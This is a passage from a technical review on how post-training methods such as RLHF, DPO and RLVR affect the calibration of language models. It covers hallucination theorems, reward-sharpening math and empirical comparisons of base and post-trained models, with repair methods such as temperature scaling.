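Only the prediction for base models could easily have failed, because the other two are about what *can* happen. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not rule out a calibrated model after reward training. To test the mechanism more directly, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted the answers well. This is a correlation within one model family on one set of problems, but it offers a way to forecast where calibration will fail without marked answers.

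All these arguments concern how well a model's probabilities match text. A base model's probabilities reflect what people write, so they track the truth only where people mostly write true answers. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory not to cover TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Why a calibrated base model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated text predictor will still produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that each training document contains no falsehoods and at most one such fact.

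Some true facts will appear in future text but not in the training data. A classical statistical estimate puts their share at about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. A calibrated model has to give statements it has never seen at least roughly that much probability in total. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so most of this probability goes to falsehoods. With high probability over the training data, the result is

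error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms.

If half of the posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem gives no such minimum for facts that appear many times, or for facts that follow rules, such as those of arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references to published articles, which usually appear in several places.

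Kalai and colleagues generalise the result by turning the model into a classifier. The classifier receives an even mix of real texts and random errors, and accepts a string as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If it misclassifies a share m of the strings, then

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof counts both kinds of misclassification. Each error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors with a total probability at least equal to the fraction of all errors they make up. The classifier also rejects a fraction 1 − p(A) of real text. The model generates strings below the threshold with that same probability, to within δ. Valid strings below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability below the threshold falls on errors.

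For arbitrary facts asked about in a prompt, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of those examples whose question is answered only once, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With an sr of 20% and a billion examples, the error rate is at least 19% minus δ. With a million examples, the third term is larger and the bound drops to about 8% minus δ. The bound could not be much higher, since Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learner whose error rate is about sr.

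### What the theorems allow a truthful model

These inequalities require a model that never errs to have a large δ, so it must be miscalibrated in the sense that δ measures. That sense is based on comparing the model with its source text, rather than its confidence with its accuracy as in ordinary calibration.

Suppose there are 100 equally common questions about birthdays, all of which the source text answers correctly. A calibrated base model has learned 80 of the dates and has no information about the other 20. On those 20 questions, it gives each possible date a probability of 1/365. Its δ is zero, and about 20% of all its replies are wrong.

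If the model instead replies "I don't know" to the 20 questions, it makes no errors, but δ rises to 0.20 because a fifth of its output is a reply that never appears in the text. The 80 answers it gives with certainty are all correct, so they are perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The higher δ shows only that the model has stopped imitating its source.

Kalai and colleagues make the same point with a system that answers from a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". They consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, and Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their own result as proof that it is inevitable. A truthful model could also state its best guess with an accurate probability, although Kalai and colleagues find a sentence like "I'm 1/365 certain" unnatural.

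The theorems also do not require the model to assign high probability to any single wrong answer. In the example, the base model's invented birthdays each have a probability of about 0.3%, so repeated sampling would produce different dates. But in a single reply, an invented "14 May" is worded the same way as a date the model has learned.

Both papers reprint an OpenAI graph that shows GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala present it as consistent with a trade-off between hallucination and calibration, but note that it comes from a multiple-choice test and so measures a different kind of calibration. The later theory, by Kalai and colleagues, weakens the connection further. Its lower bound on the error rate has no δ term for multiple-choice questions with one right option and no "I don't know", so miscalibration cannot reduce that bound.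 GPT-4's drop in calibration on that test therefore needs another explanation, and the mathematics of rewards provides one.

### Rewards with a penalty for drift

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty that keeps the new model π close to the old one π₀. Training then maximises

average reward − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

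π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for response y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the optimum is unique, and that maximising the objective is the same as minimising the divergence from it.

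Suppose a calibrated model gives the likelier of two possible answers a probability of 0.6, and the reward for that answer is 2β higher than the reward for the other. Training raises the answer's odds from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, or a probability of 0.92. Its chance of being right is still 0.6, so the expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.34.

A reward for correct answers alone can create such a gap. Suppose a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.6 on each of many questions it cannot tell apart, and that answer is right 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the favoured answer earns 0.6 on average and the alternative earns 0.4. The gap of 0.2 equals 2β when β is 0.1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β in RLHF and DPO as 0.01 to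 0.1.

If the favoured answer is right with probability p, the optimum adds (2p − 1)/β to its log-odds. The table shows the resulting probability that the model gives that answer.

| Chance of being right, and probability before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.99996 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | above 0.99999 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.99 | above 0.99999 |
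| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 | above 0.99999 |

The order of the probabilities stays the same, so in principle AUROC is unchanged and a developer could recalibrate the model completely. In practice, a tester who estimates confidence by sampling ten or even fifty replies to each question could not distinguish 0.99 from 0.99996, so the estimates would lose much of their resolution.

This calculation assumes that the model learns nothing that helps it tell the questions apart. On questions where training does teach it the answers, accuracy rises along with confidence, so the higher confidence may be justified. The overconfidence comes from questions on which the model is still guessing.

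In RLHF, the reward reflects what raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues prove that when raters choose between two responses, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times s^(1/β), where s is the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1 and two responses that were equally likely before training, an 80% preference becomes a probability of 99.9999%. They predict poor calibration as a result. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the raters were right, since even accurate raters who agree 80% of the time would produce a near-certain answer.

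Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the pursuit of average reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula reconciles the two accounts. Sharpness depends on the reward divided by β, so a stronger penalty limits it, but the same β also keeps the model close to its old answers. Slocum and colleagues propose separate coefficients for diversity and closeness to the old model.

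### Rewards without the penalty

Some developers drop the penalty. In the two-answer example, a model that gives the likelier answer with probability q then earns an average reward of

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best policy is always to give the likeliest answer. This makes sampled replies more truthful, since they are right 60% of the time instead of 52%. It also raises the answer probability to 1. Both changes come from the same increase in q.

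Kalai and colleagues add that under 0/1 grading "I don't know" is never the best reply, however unsure the model is, because even a poor guess has some chance of a point. In their review of ten influential benchmarks, nine used this kind of grading and gave no credit for abstaining. (Penalties for wrong answers change the calculation.)

Without a term that rewards diversity, a 0/1 reward allows a model to collapse onto a single wording but does not require it. If several responses are correct, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the full reward, as Dymetman points out. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) states that *any* optimal policy for such a reward puts all its probability on one response, but its proof shows only that *some* optimal policy does. Collapse onto one wording would lower the measured diversity of a model's replies without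 affecting its sampling confidence.

Dymetman also shows that as β approaches zero, the penalised optimum approaches the old model restricted to correct responses. Suppose a model gives three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and gives the remaining 0.50 to wrong ones. In the limit, the correct responses get 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their proportions the same. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. If so, and β is very small, a policy that is correct 98% of the time but heavily favours one response scores higher on the objective than one that is correct 93% of the time and keeps the old proportions. Dymetman argues that this pushes real training to concentrate probability on a few responses, and illustrates the effect with a toy model.

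Ma and colleagues argue informally that the resulting confidence spreads to new questions. A network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on one question extends to similar ones, even if their answers differ. Ma and colleagues also prove that the training directions for accuracy and calibration conflict, assuming that the model is already overconfident and that its confidence rises with correctness. In an underconfident model, the two directions would agree. The theorem may explain why overconfidence is hard to train away, but because it assumes overconfidence, it does not show how overconfidence arises.

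None of this predicts what happens to stated confidence. A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence the model states, so *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classifies it as biased toward neither overconfidence nor underconfidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its stated confidence still ended up near certainty. The reward did not ask for that outcome, but it did nothing to prevent it. (A reward that includes a proper scoring rule does.)

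### The DPO margin

DPO starts from the same optimum as penalised reinforcement learning. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) sets out how the method rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when the method compares them. Let the margin Δ be the logarithm of π/π₀ for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the loss on the pair is

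−ln σ(βΔ),

and its slope with respect to Δ is −β σ(−βΔ).

This slope is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. With β = 0.1, the size of the slope is 0.05 at a margin of 0, 0.0007 at 50 and 0.000005 at 100. If a pair appears only once in the data, with one response marked as preferred, the loss on that pair has no minimum at any finite margin.

When raters disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin. If 80% of the labels for a pair favour one response, the minimum is where σ(βΔ) = 0.8. With β = 0.1, the margin Δ is then 13.9, which multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by about a million. This agrees with Slocum and colleagues' result.

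The DPO loss is a log score for the forecast that raters will prefer one response to the other, so the local-optimality argument applies to that forecast, whose probability is σ(βΔ). Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of an 80% preference requires the model to choose one response over the other with near-certainty.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, prove that the slope never vanishes and conclude that training drives the margin to infinity. The proof shows only that training pushes the margin upward. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the slope shrinks as the margin grows. The margin can also grow because the rejected response becomes less likely, even if the preferred one does not become more likely.

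In their own experiments, the outcome varied between models. When they trained a Mistral model with DPO for ten passes through the data, the gap between the scores of its two most likely tokens grew from 3.61 to 4.51, which raises the odds between those tokens from about 37 to 1 to about 91 to 1. A Qwen3 model showed no runaway growth in this gap.

Huang and colleagues also trained the Mistral model with a ceiling on the DPO margin. The token gap stayed below 3.8, and after ten passes the model made 1,480 errors at 95% confidence or more, compared with 2,137 under ordinary DPO. But ECE still rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with the ceiling, and to 0.41 without it. Accuracy stayed at about 48% with the ceiling and fell to 43% without it. If both models were overconfident across the whole range of confidence, their average confidence rose by about 8 percentage points in each case. In that case, unbounded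 margins cannot account for most of the rise.

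## Calibration before and after post-training

If post-training can sharpen the probabilities of a roughly calibrated base model, the two models should differ in calibration when they answer the same questions. Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022 and found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, especially with a few worked examples in the prompt, while models trained with RLHF were overconfident. He, Cui and colleagues (2023) note in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* that a fixed temperature corrected much of this error.

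To apply a temperature T, the software divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by T before converting them to probabilities. Between two answers, this raises the odds to the power 1/T, so a T above 1 moves the probabilities closer to even. The theory of rewards suggests why a single temperature can correct so much of the miscalibration. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, training raised probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99996. A temperature of 5.9 brings them back to 0.60, 0.69 and 0.85. The order of the answers does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

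OpenAI published its graph of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training in 2023, but other developers did not start publishing such comparisons. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Outside researchers can repeat the comparison only when a developer releases both versions of a model, so nearly all the later evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters.

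### Which stage does the damage

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B on several sets of instructions, including 52,000 instructions and replies that an OpenAI model had generated. They measured answer probability on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction tuning worsened calibration on all three, and more so with machine-generated data. The damage was smaller when fine-tuning trained only a small number of weights. RLHF after instruction tuning changed calibration little. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, so a drop in accuracy does not explain the higher ECE.

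He et al. compared Llama and Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on seven multiple-choice tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) was higher after post-training at every size. They also used MMLU to measure how confidence changed at each stage of two training pipelines. In AlpacaFarm, which takes Llama 7B through instruction tuning and RLHF, confidence rose at every stage. In Zephyr, which takes Mistral 7B through instruction tuning and DPO, confidence stayed the same during instruction tuning and rose sharply during DPO. The instruction-tuned Mistral was the only post-trained model they tested that kept its base model's calibration.

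To explain the harm, He and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. A model that sees a multiple-choice question may be unsure which option is right, and it may also be unsure whether to begin its reply with a letter or with something else, such as "Let's think step by step". The probability of an answer is the product of the two:

p(answer | question) = p(answer | question, format) × p(format | question).

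Suppose a base model gives 40% probability to replies that begin with an answer letter, including 28% to "B". Its confidence in B looks like 0.28, but among replies in the right format it is 0.70. Roughly the same thing happened when He and colleagues gave base models no examples. The models put little total probability on the letters, so they looked underconfident. Five examples in the prompt made the format clear, and the models' confidence in their answers was then well calibrated.

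Post-training needs to change only the format of a model's replies, but it also changes the probabilities the model assigns to answers. He and colleagues conclude that common training methods cannot separate uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about the format, so a model that learns to answer directly also becomes more confident in its answers. Examples in the prompt still changed the format of the post-trained models' replies but hardly improved the models' calibration, which fits the view that training had changed the answer probabilities.

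Huang and colleagues tested four checkpoints of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B in documented training stages. They asked each checkpoint 22,267 short factual questions and counted the answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage. The last column of the table shows the share of confident answers that were wrong.

| Stage | Right, at 0.95 or more | Wrong, at 0.95 or more | Errors among confident answers |
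|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| After instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13.5% |

After each stage, confident errors made up a larger share of all answers, and the error rate among confident answers rose. Instruction tuning doubled that error rate, in line with the findings of Zhu and colleagues. DPO added the most confident errors (363, compared with 195 from instruction tuning and 231 from RLVR). RLVR, the only stage that rewards answers for being correct, had a moderate effect. But each stage builds on the one before, so the figures cannot show how RLVR would have affected a base model.

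Huang and colleagues also tested the Zephyr series. Its average answer grew from about 3 tokens to 11 and then to more than 30, which makes counts based on whole answers hard to compare, so they looked at the first token. The score gap between the two most likely first tokens was 1.59 in the base model, 1.47 after instruction tuning and 3.85 after DPO. This matches what He and colleagues saw in the same series. The first token's entropy, which measures the overall spread of its probabilities, had already fallen from 3.15 to 1.98 during instruction tuning. One plausible reading is that instruction tuning reduced the number of ways to begin a reply, and DPO then increased the model's confidence in one answer over another.

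Instruction tuning therefore has varying effects on calibration. It harmed calibration in LLaMA-7B and Tülu 3 but barely changed Mistral's confidence on MMLU. These cases differed in both training data and base model.

### Results that depend on the measure

Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, found cases where post-training appeared to improve calibration. Expected calibration error fell for OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, and for Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions of MMLU.

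They also calculated static calibration error, which uses the probabilities of all the options, whereas ECE uses only that of the chosen option. They measured confidence in three ways: from the summed scores of all the tokens in an option's text, from the lowest token score in that text, and from the option's letter. With summed scores, the three improvements became increases in error or negligible changes under static calibration error. With the lowest score, four combinations of model and task still improved, by 1% to 6%. With letters, calibration got worse for every model on every task.

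Oh and Hwang consider the letter the best reading because the texts of the options often overlap. Four masses in kilograms may differ only in an exponent, so the tokens they share don't help identify the right one. This is a good reason to prefer the letter, although letters also introduce the format problem that He and colleagues describe. The claim of consistent harm rests on one of several combinations of reading and error measure that Oh and Hwang tried.

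In principle, the damage need not extend to the confidence a model states. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that when models trained with human feedback stated their confidence in words or numbers, it was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Later tests of base and post-trained pairs complicate this result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They presented each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn as the answer and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. The table gives averages over the six pairs.

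| Reading | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Brier, base | Brier, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Stated in words | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The base and post-trained versions of each model rate the same claims here, so their Brier scores are directly comparable. The scores got worse after post-training on all three readings. A model that always answered "25%" would score 0.19, and the base models' P(True) is the only average in the table that is better than that.

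These results do not refute Tian and colleagues. Three of every four options are wrong by design, so any tendency to agree with the answer shown makes the results much worse. A user normally sees the model's confidence only in the answer it chose, which is right much more often. However, the experiment does show that stated confidence also deteriorates after post-training, so asking for a number does not recover the base model's calibration.

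### Confident errors on short factual questions

Multiple-choice tests limit how badly a model can do, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues asked for free-form answers instead. Of their 22,267 questions, 12,509 came from PopQA, a set generated from a database of facts about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The other 9,758 came from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts. Each model gave its most probable answer, and software compared it with the accepted names for the correct answer. The arrows in the table run from the base model to the post-trained one.

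| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers at 0.95 or more | Errors among answers at 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
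| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The number of confident errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. Part of this increase reflects a general rise in confidence, because confident correct answers also became more common. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the number of answers with confidence of 0.95 or more grew almost fourfold, and the share of them that were wrong also grew fourfold, so confident errors increased sixteenfold. Among answers at that confidence level, one in 38 was wrong for the base model and one in nine for the post-trained version.

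Two annotators checked 500 of the errors, 100 from each model family, and confirmed 493 as clear factual mistakes. Most of the other seven were wording issues, such as a nickname missing from the list of accepted answers.

Accuracy also fell in all five pairs, which by itself would raise an overconfident model's ECE. The drop in accuracy equals between 22% and 41% of the rise in ECE, depending on the model, so most of the rise must come from higher confidence. The drop in accuracy is less certain, because Huang and colleagues' separate breakdown by question set shows Mistral-7B's accuracy rising from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. Both tables show many more confident errors after post-training, so it is much more certain that these errors increased than by how much.

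The confidence measure adds further doubt about the size of the effect. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the first token of a four-token name has a probability of 0.60 and the other three have 0.99 each, the whole name has a probability of 0.58, but the geometric mean is 0.87. A model can therefore be unsure which person to name and still get a high score, because the rest of a name is easy to predict from its start. The base models' scores have the same distortion, and their ECE was still low. But if post-training also changes how long or predictable the answers are, the comparison mixes that change with a change in certainty about the facts.

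Repeated sampling gives some independent evidence. Huang and colleagues took confident errors from two post-trained models and sampled each question ten more times with some randomness. The Mistral model repeated the same false name in 68% of cases and the Qwen model in 72%. Among answers with confidence of 0.95 or more, agreement between samples hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen). Answer probability did somewhat better, at 0.66 and 0.72. Discarding the 20% of these answers with the lowest probability raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen.

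### The chat template and the author of an answer

Post-trained models normally receive their input in a chat template, which puts markers around each turn to show whether the user or the model wrote it. Base models have no such template, so a difference in calibration between the two versions may come from the training, the markers, or both.

Huang and colleagues tested three models with and without the template. The numbers are errors at a confidence of 0.95 or more:

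| Model | Base | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their numbers do not support this. Without the template, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA, so removing it eliminated about half the increase or more in every case. In their introduction, they also report that confident errors without the template were 4.1 to 6.0 times the base level, which leaves out Mistral's 13.7. The prompts differed as well as the weights, because the base models' prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to give only a name, while the prompt without the template contained just the question. The test does show that confident errors stay well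 above the base level without the template.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a better-matched test on MMLU. They gave the base and post-trained models an identical prompt without the template, then added the template for the post-trained models. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template, and 0.220 with it. Accuracy, in the same order, was 68.1%, 71.8%, and 72.9%. The change in weights therefore accounts for 83% of the rise in ECE on this test. Because accuracy also rose, confidence must have risen by more than ECE did.

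Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. The average confidence of the base version was at most 56%. With the template, the post-trained version had an error rate of 0.419 and a Brier score of 0.416, about what a model gets by putting nearly 100% on every answer it picks. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe these scores as averages over all four options, but the values are too high for that and fit the chosen answer alone.)

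The two studies may disagree about the template because their tasks differ. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to produce a letter, so the template has little to change. When the model answers freely, the template can change the wording and length of the whole reply, and therefore the geometric mean.

The template also shows who wrote an answer, which separately affects the model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same option in either the model's turn or the user's turn, then asked for a confidence. When the answer appeared as the model's own, average confidence was 16 percentage points higher by P(True), 18 points higher as a stated percentage and 27 points higher in words. ECE was also higher, by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Only one of a question's four options can be correct, so their confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on how confidence was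 measured, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

The same pattern held on grade-school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options. It also held for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose confidence was 8 to 22 points higher for answers in its own turn. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats its own past output as evidence that it had been confident. But the researchers put each option in the model's turn, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. Differences in the prompts may also explain part of the gap, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

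The finding suggests that anyone who asks a model for its confidence can easily get a better-calibrated response by presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this makes calibration nearly as good as that of the base models, and sometimes better. It changes only the confidence that the model gives when asked, so it doesn't help a user who reads only the original answer.

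### Three training methods on the same data

Released models differ in many ways at once, including their training data. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) held the data fixed and trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for 1,600 steps with each of three methods. These were supervised fine-tuning, RLVR with only a weak penalty for drift, and DPO. The data came from seven tasks, four with fixed labels and three with free answers. For fixed labels, they measured confidence as the chosen label's share of the total probability of all the labels. For free answers, they used the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct.

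| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| RLVR | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell under all three methods and only DPO's AUROC got worse, although the abstract states that RLVR and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Under RLVR, ECE fell by 0.028 and accuracy rose by 0.024, so nearly all of the improvement in ECE is what we would expect if the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed the same. Xie and colleagues give the same explanation in their discussion.

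Reward training did so little further harm because the starting model's confidence was already close to the maximum. Its developers had finished it with reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues sorted its answers to a set of common-sense questions by confidence and divided them into tenths. After RLVR, each of the top nine tenths had an average confidence of 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 54% to 98%. Before RLVR, the top eight tenths had already been at 1.000. On TriviaQA, the model trained with RLVR had close to zero confidence in half of its answers, yet the best tenth of that half was right 44% of the time. Sharpening had pushed confidence to both ends of the scale, leaving the model underconfident about some answers and overconfident about others.

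Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved both ECE and AUROC, but this does not show that ordinary instruction tuning is safe. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, with the right "Yes" or "No" attached. Supervised fine-tuning therefore applied the log score directly to the probability that Xie and colleagues later tested. RLVR rewarded the model for judging correctly, which favours whichever of "Yes" and "No" is likelier, however narrow the difference. DPO had even less to learn from on mathematics and trivia, because the rejected response was an empty string rather than a wrong answer. The experiment shows how much the objective matters when a model learns to judge its own answers. (Adding a calibration term to the reward is another way to change that objective.)

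### What repair achieves

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, compared temperature scaling with further training. They chose four post-trained models because they were poorly calibrated. They fine-tuned each one on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three test sets, using the log loss on the letter of the right answer, a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. For temperature scaling, they set the temperature using a separate set of questions.

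| Model | ECE before repair | After temperature scaling | After fine-tuning | Accuracy, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Rescaling with a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. It should have removed nearly all of the error if post-training had sharpened every probability by the same factor, so the distortion must be more uneven than in the two-answer example. Fine-tuning removed more of the error in all four cases without reducing accuracy. The recalibrated models also did about as well as before when judges compared their replies with those of other models.

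On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions not used in the repair, fine-tuning kept its advantage for Olmo 2 (an ECE of 0.02, against 0.12 with temperature scaling) and Mistral (0.04 against 0.10). The two methods were equal for the Llama model, and temperature scaling did slightly better for Vicuna.

Xiao and colleagues also define a target model as the most accurate one that is perfectly calibrated. They argue that a model below the target's accuracy can become calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it must have some calibration error. The second claim follows from the definition, and nobody knows the target's accuracy for a given network. They saw a trade-off when they trained the models on the text of the questions as well as the answers. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 62% to 83% on questions from the same sources, but its ECE was 0.09 even with an added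 penalty for miscalibration. On ARC-Challenge, its accuracy was 80%, no higher than with the simpler repair.

Better calibration also gives developers more control over how often a model searches for information. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer falls below a threshold. With the original Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because almost every confidence was near 0 or 1. With the version recalibrated by supervised fine-tuning, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, that version searched for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

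These repairs are made after calibration has been damaged, whereas a ceiling on the DPO margin is meant to prevent the damage. How much the ceiling helps depends on how long training runs. In the Mistral experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model made 1,591 confident errors with the ceiling and 1,630 without it after one pass through the preference data, and ECE was nearly the same. The difference was greatest after eight passes, with 1,559 errors with the ceiling and 2,409 without it. The ceiling therefore protects mainly against overtraining. It did not remove the overconfidence the model already had before the experiment.

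Changing the prompt did not help much in these tests either. Telling the model to say "I do not know" when unsure removed under 6% of its confident errors and kept only 65% of its correct answers. Taking a vote among ten samples removed 7% of the confident errors and kept 97% of the correct answers, which fits the finding that the model tends to repeat its confident errors.

### Why the results differ

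Three of these studies tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or a model built on it, and they give very different impressions of its calibration. Xiao and colleagues found the calibration of Meta's own version decent, so they left it out of their experiments. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.167 for Meta's post-trained version on MMLU, and Huang and colleagues measured 0.262 on short factual questions.

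Some of the variation comes from the base model and the training recipe. Tülu 3 has the same base model as Meta's version but different post-training, and Xiao and colleagues picked it as the harder case. Oh and Hwang found that the order of the models hardly changed from task to task. When confidence was read from the answer letters, calibration error rose by the largest proportion in OLMo-7B and the smallest in Qwen2-72B on every test. They attribute this to the data and methods of post-training, since the networks themselves are similar. Size may also matter, because OLMo-7B is among the smallest of these models and Qwen2-72B is the largest.

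How large the calibration error can get depends on the confidence measure. On four-option questions, the chosen letter has a probability of at least 0.25 when the four letters' probabilities are normalized to sum to 1, and guessing earns 25% accuracy. On free-answer questions about obscure facts, accuracy can fall close to zero while the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities stays high. A larger ECE on free answers therefore doesn't prove that training did more harm there than on multiple-choice questions.

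Prompts can bias the comparison in either direction. A base model given no examples may look underconfident because of its uncertainty about the format, which makes post-training look better than it is. Huang and colleagues gave examples only to the base models, which may have raised their accuracy relative to the post-trained models. The MMLU test with an identical prompt and no template avoids both problems, and ECE still rose in all six pairs, by between 0.02 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 0.32 (Gemma 3 4B).

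## Experiments that add calibration to the reward for correct answers

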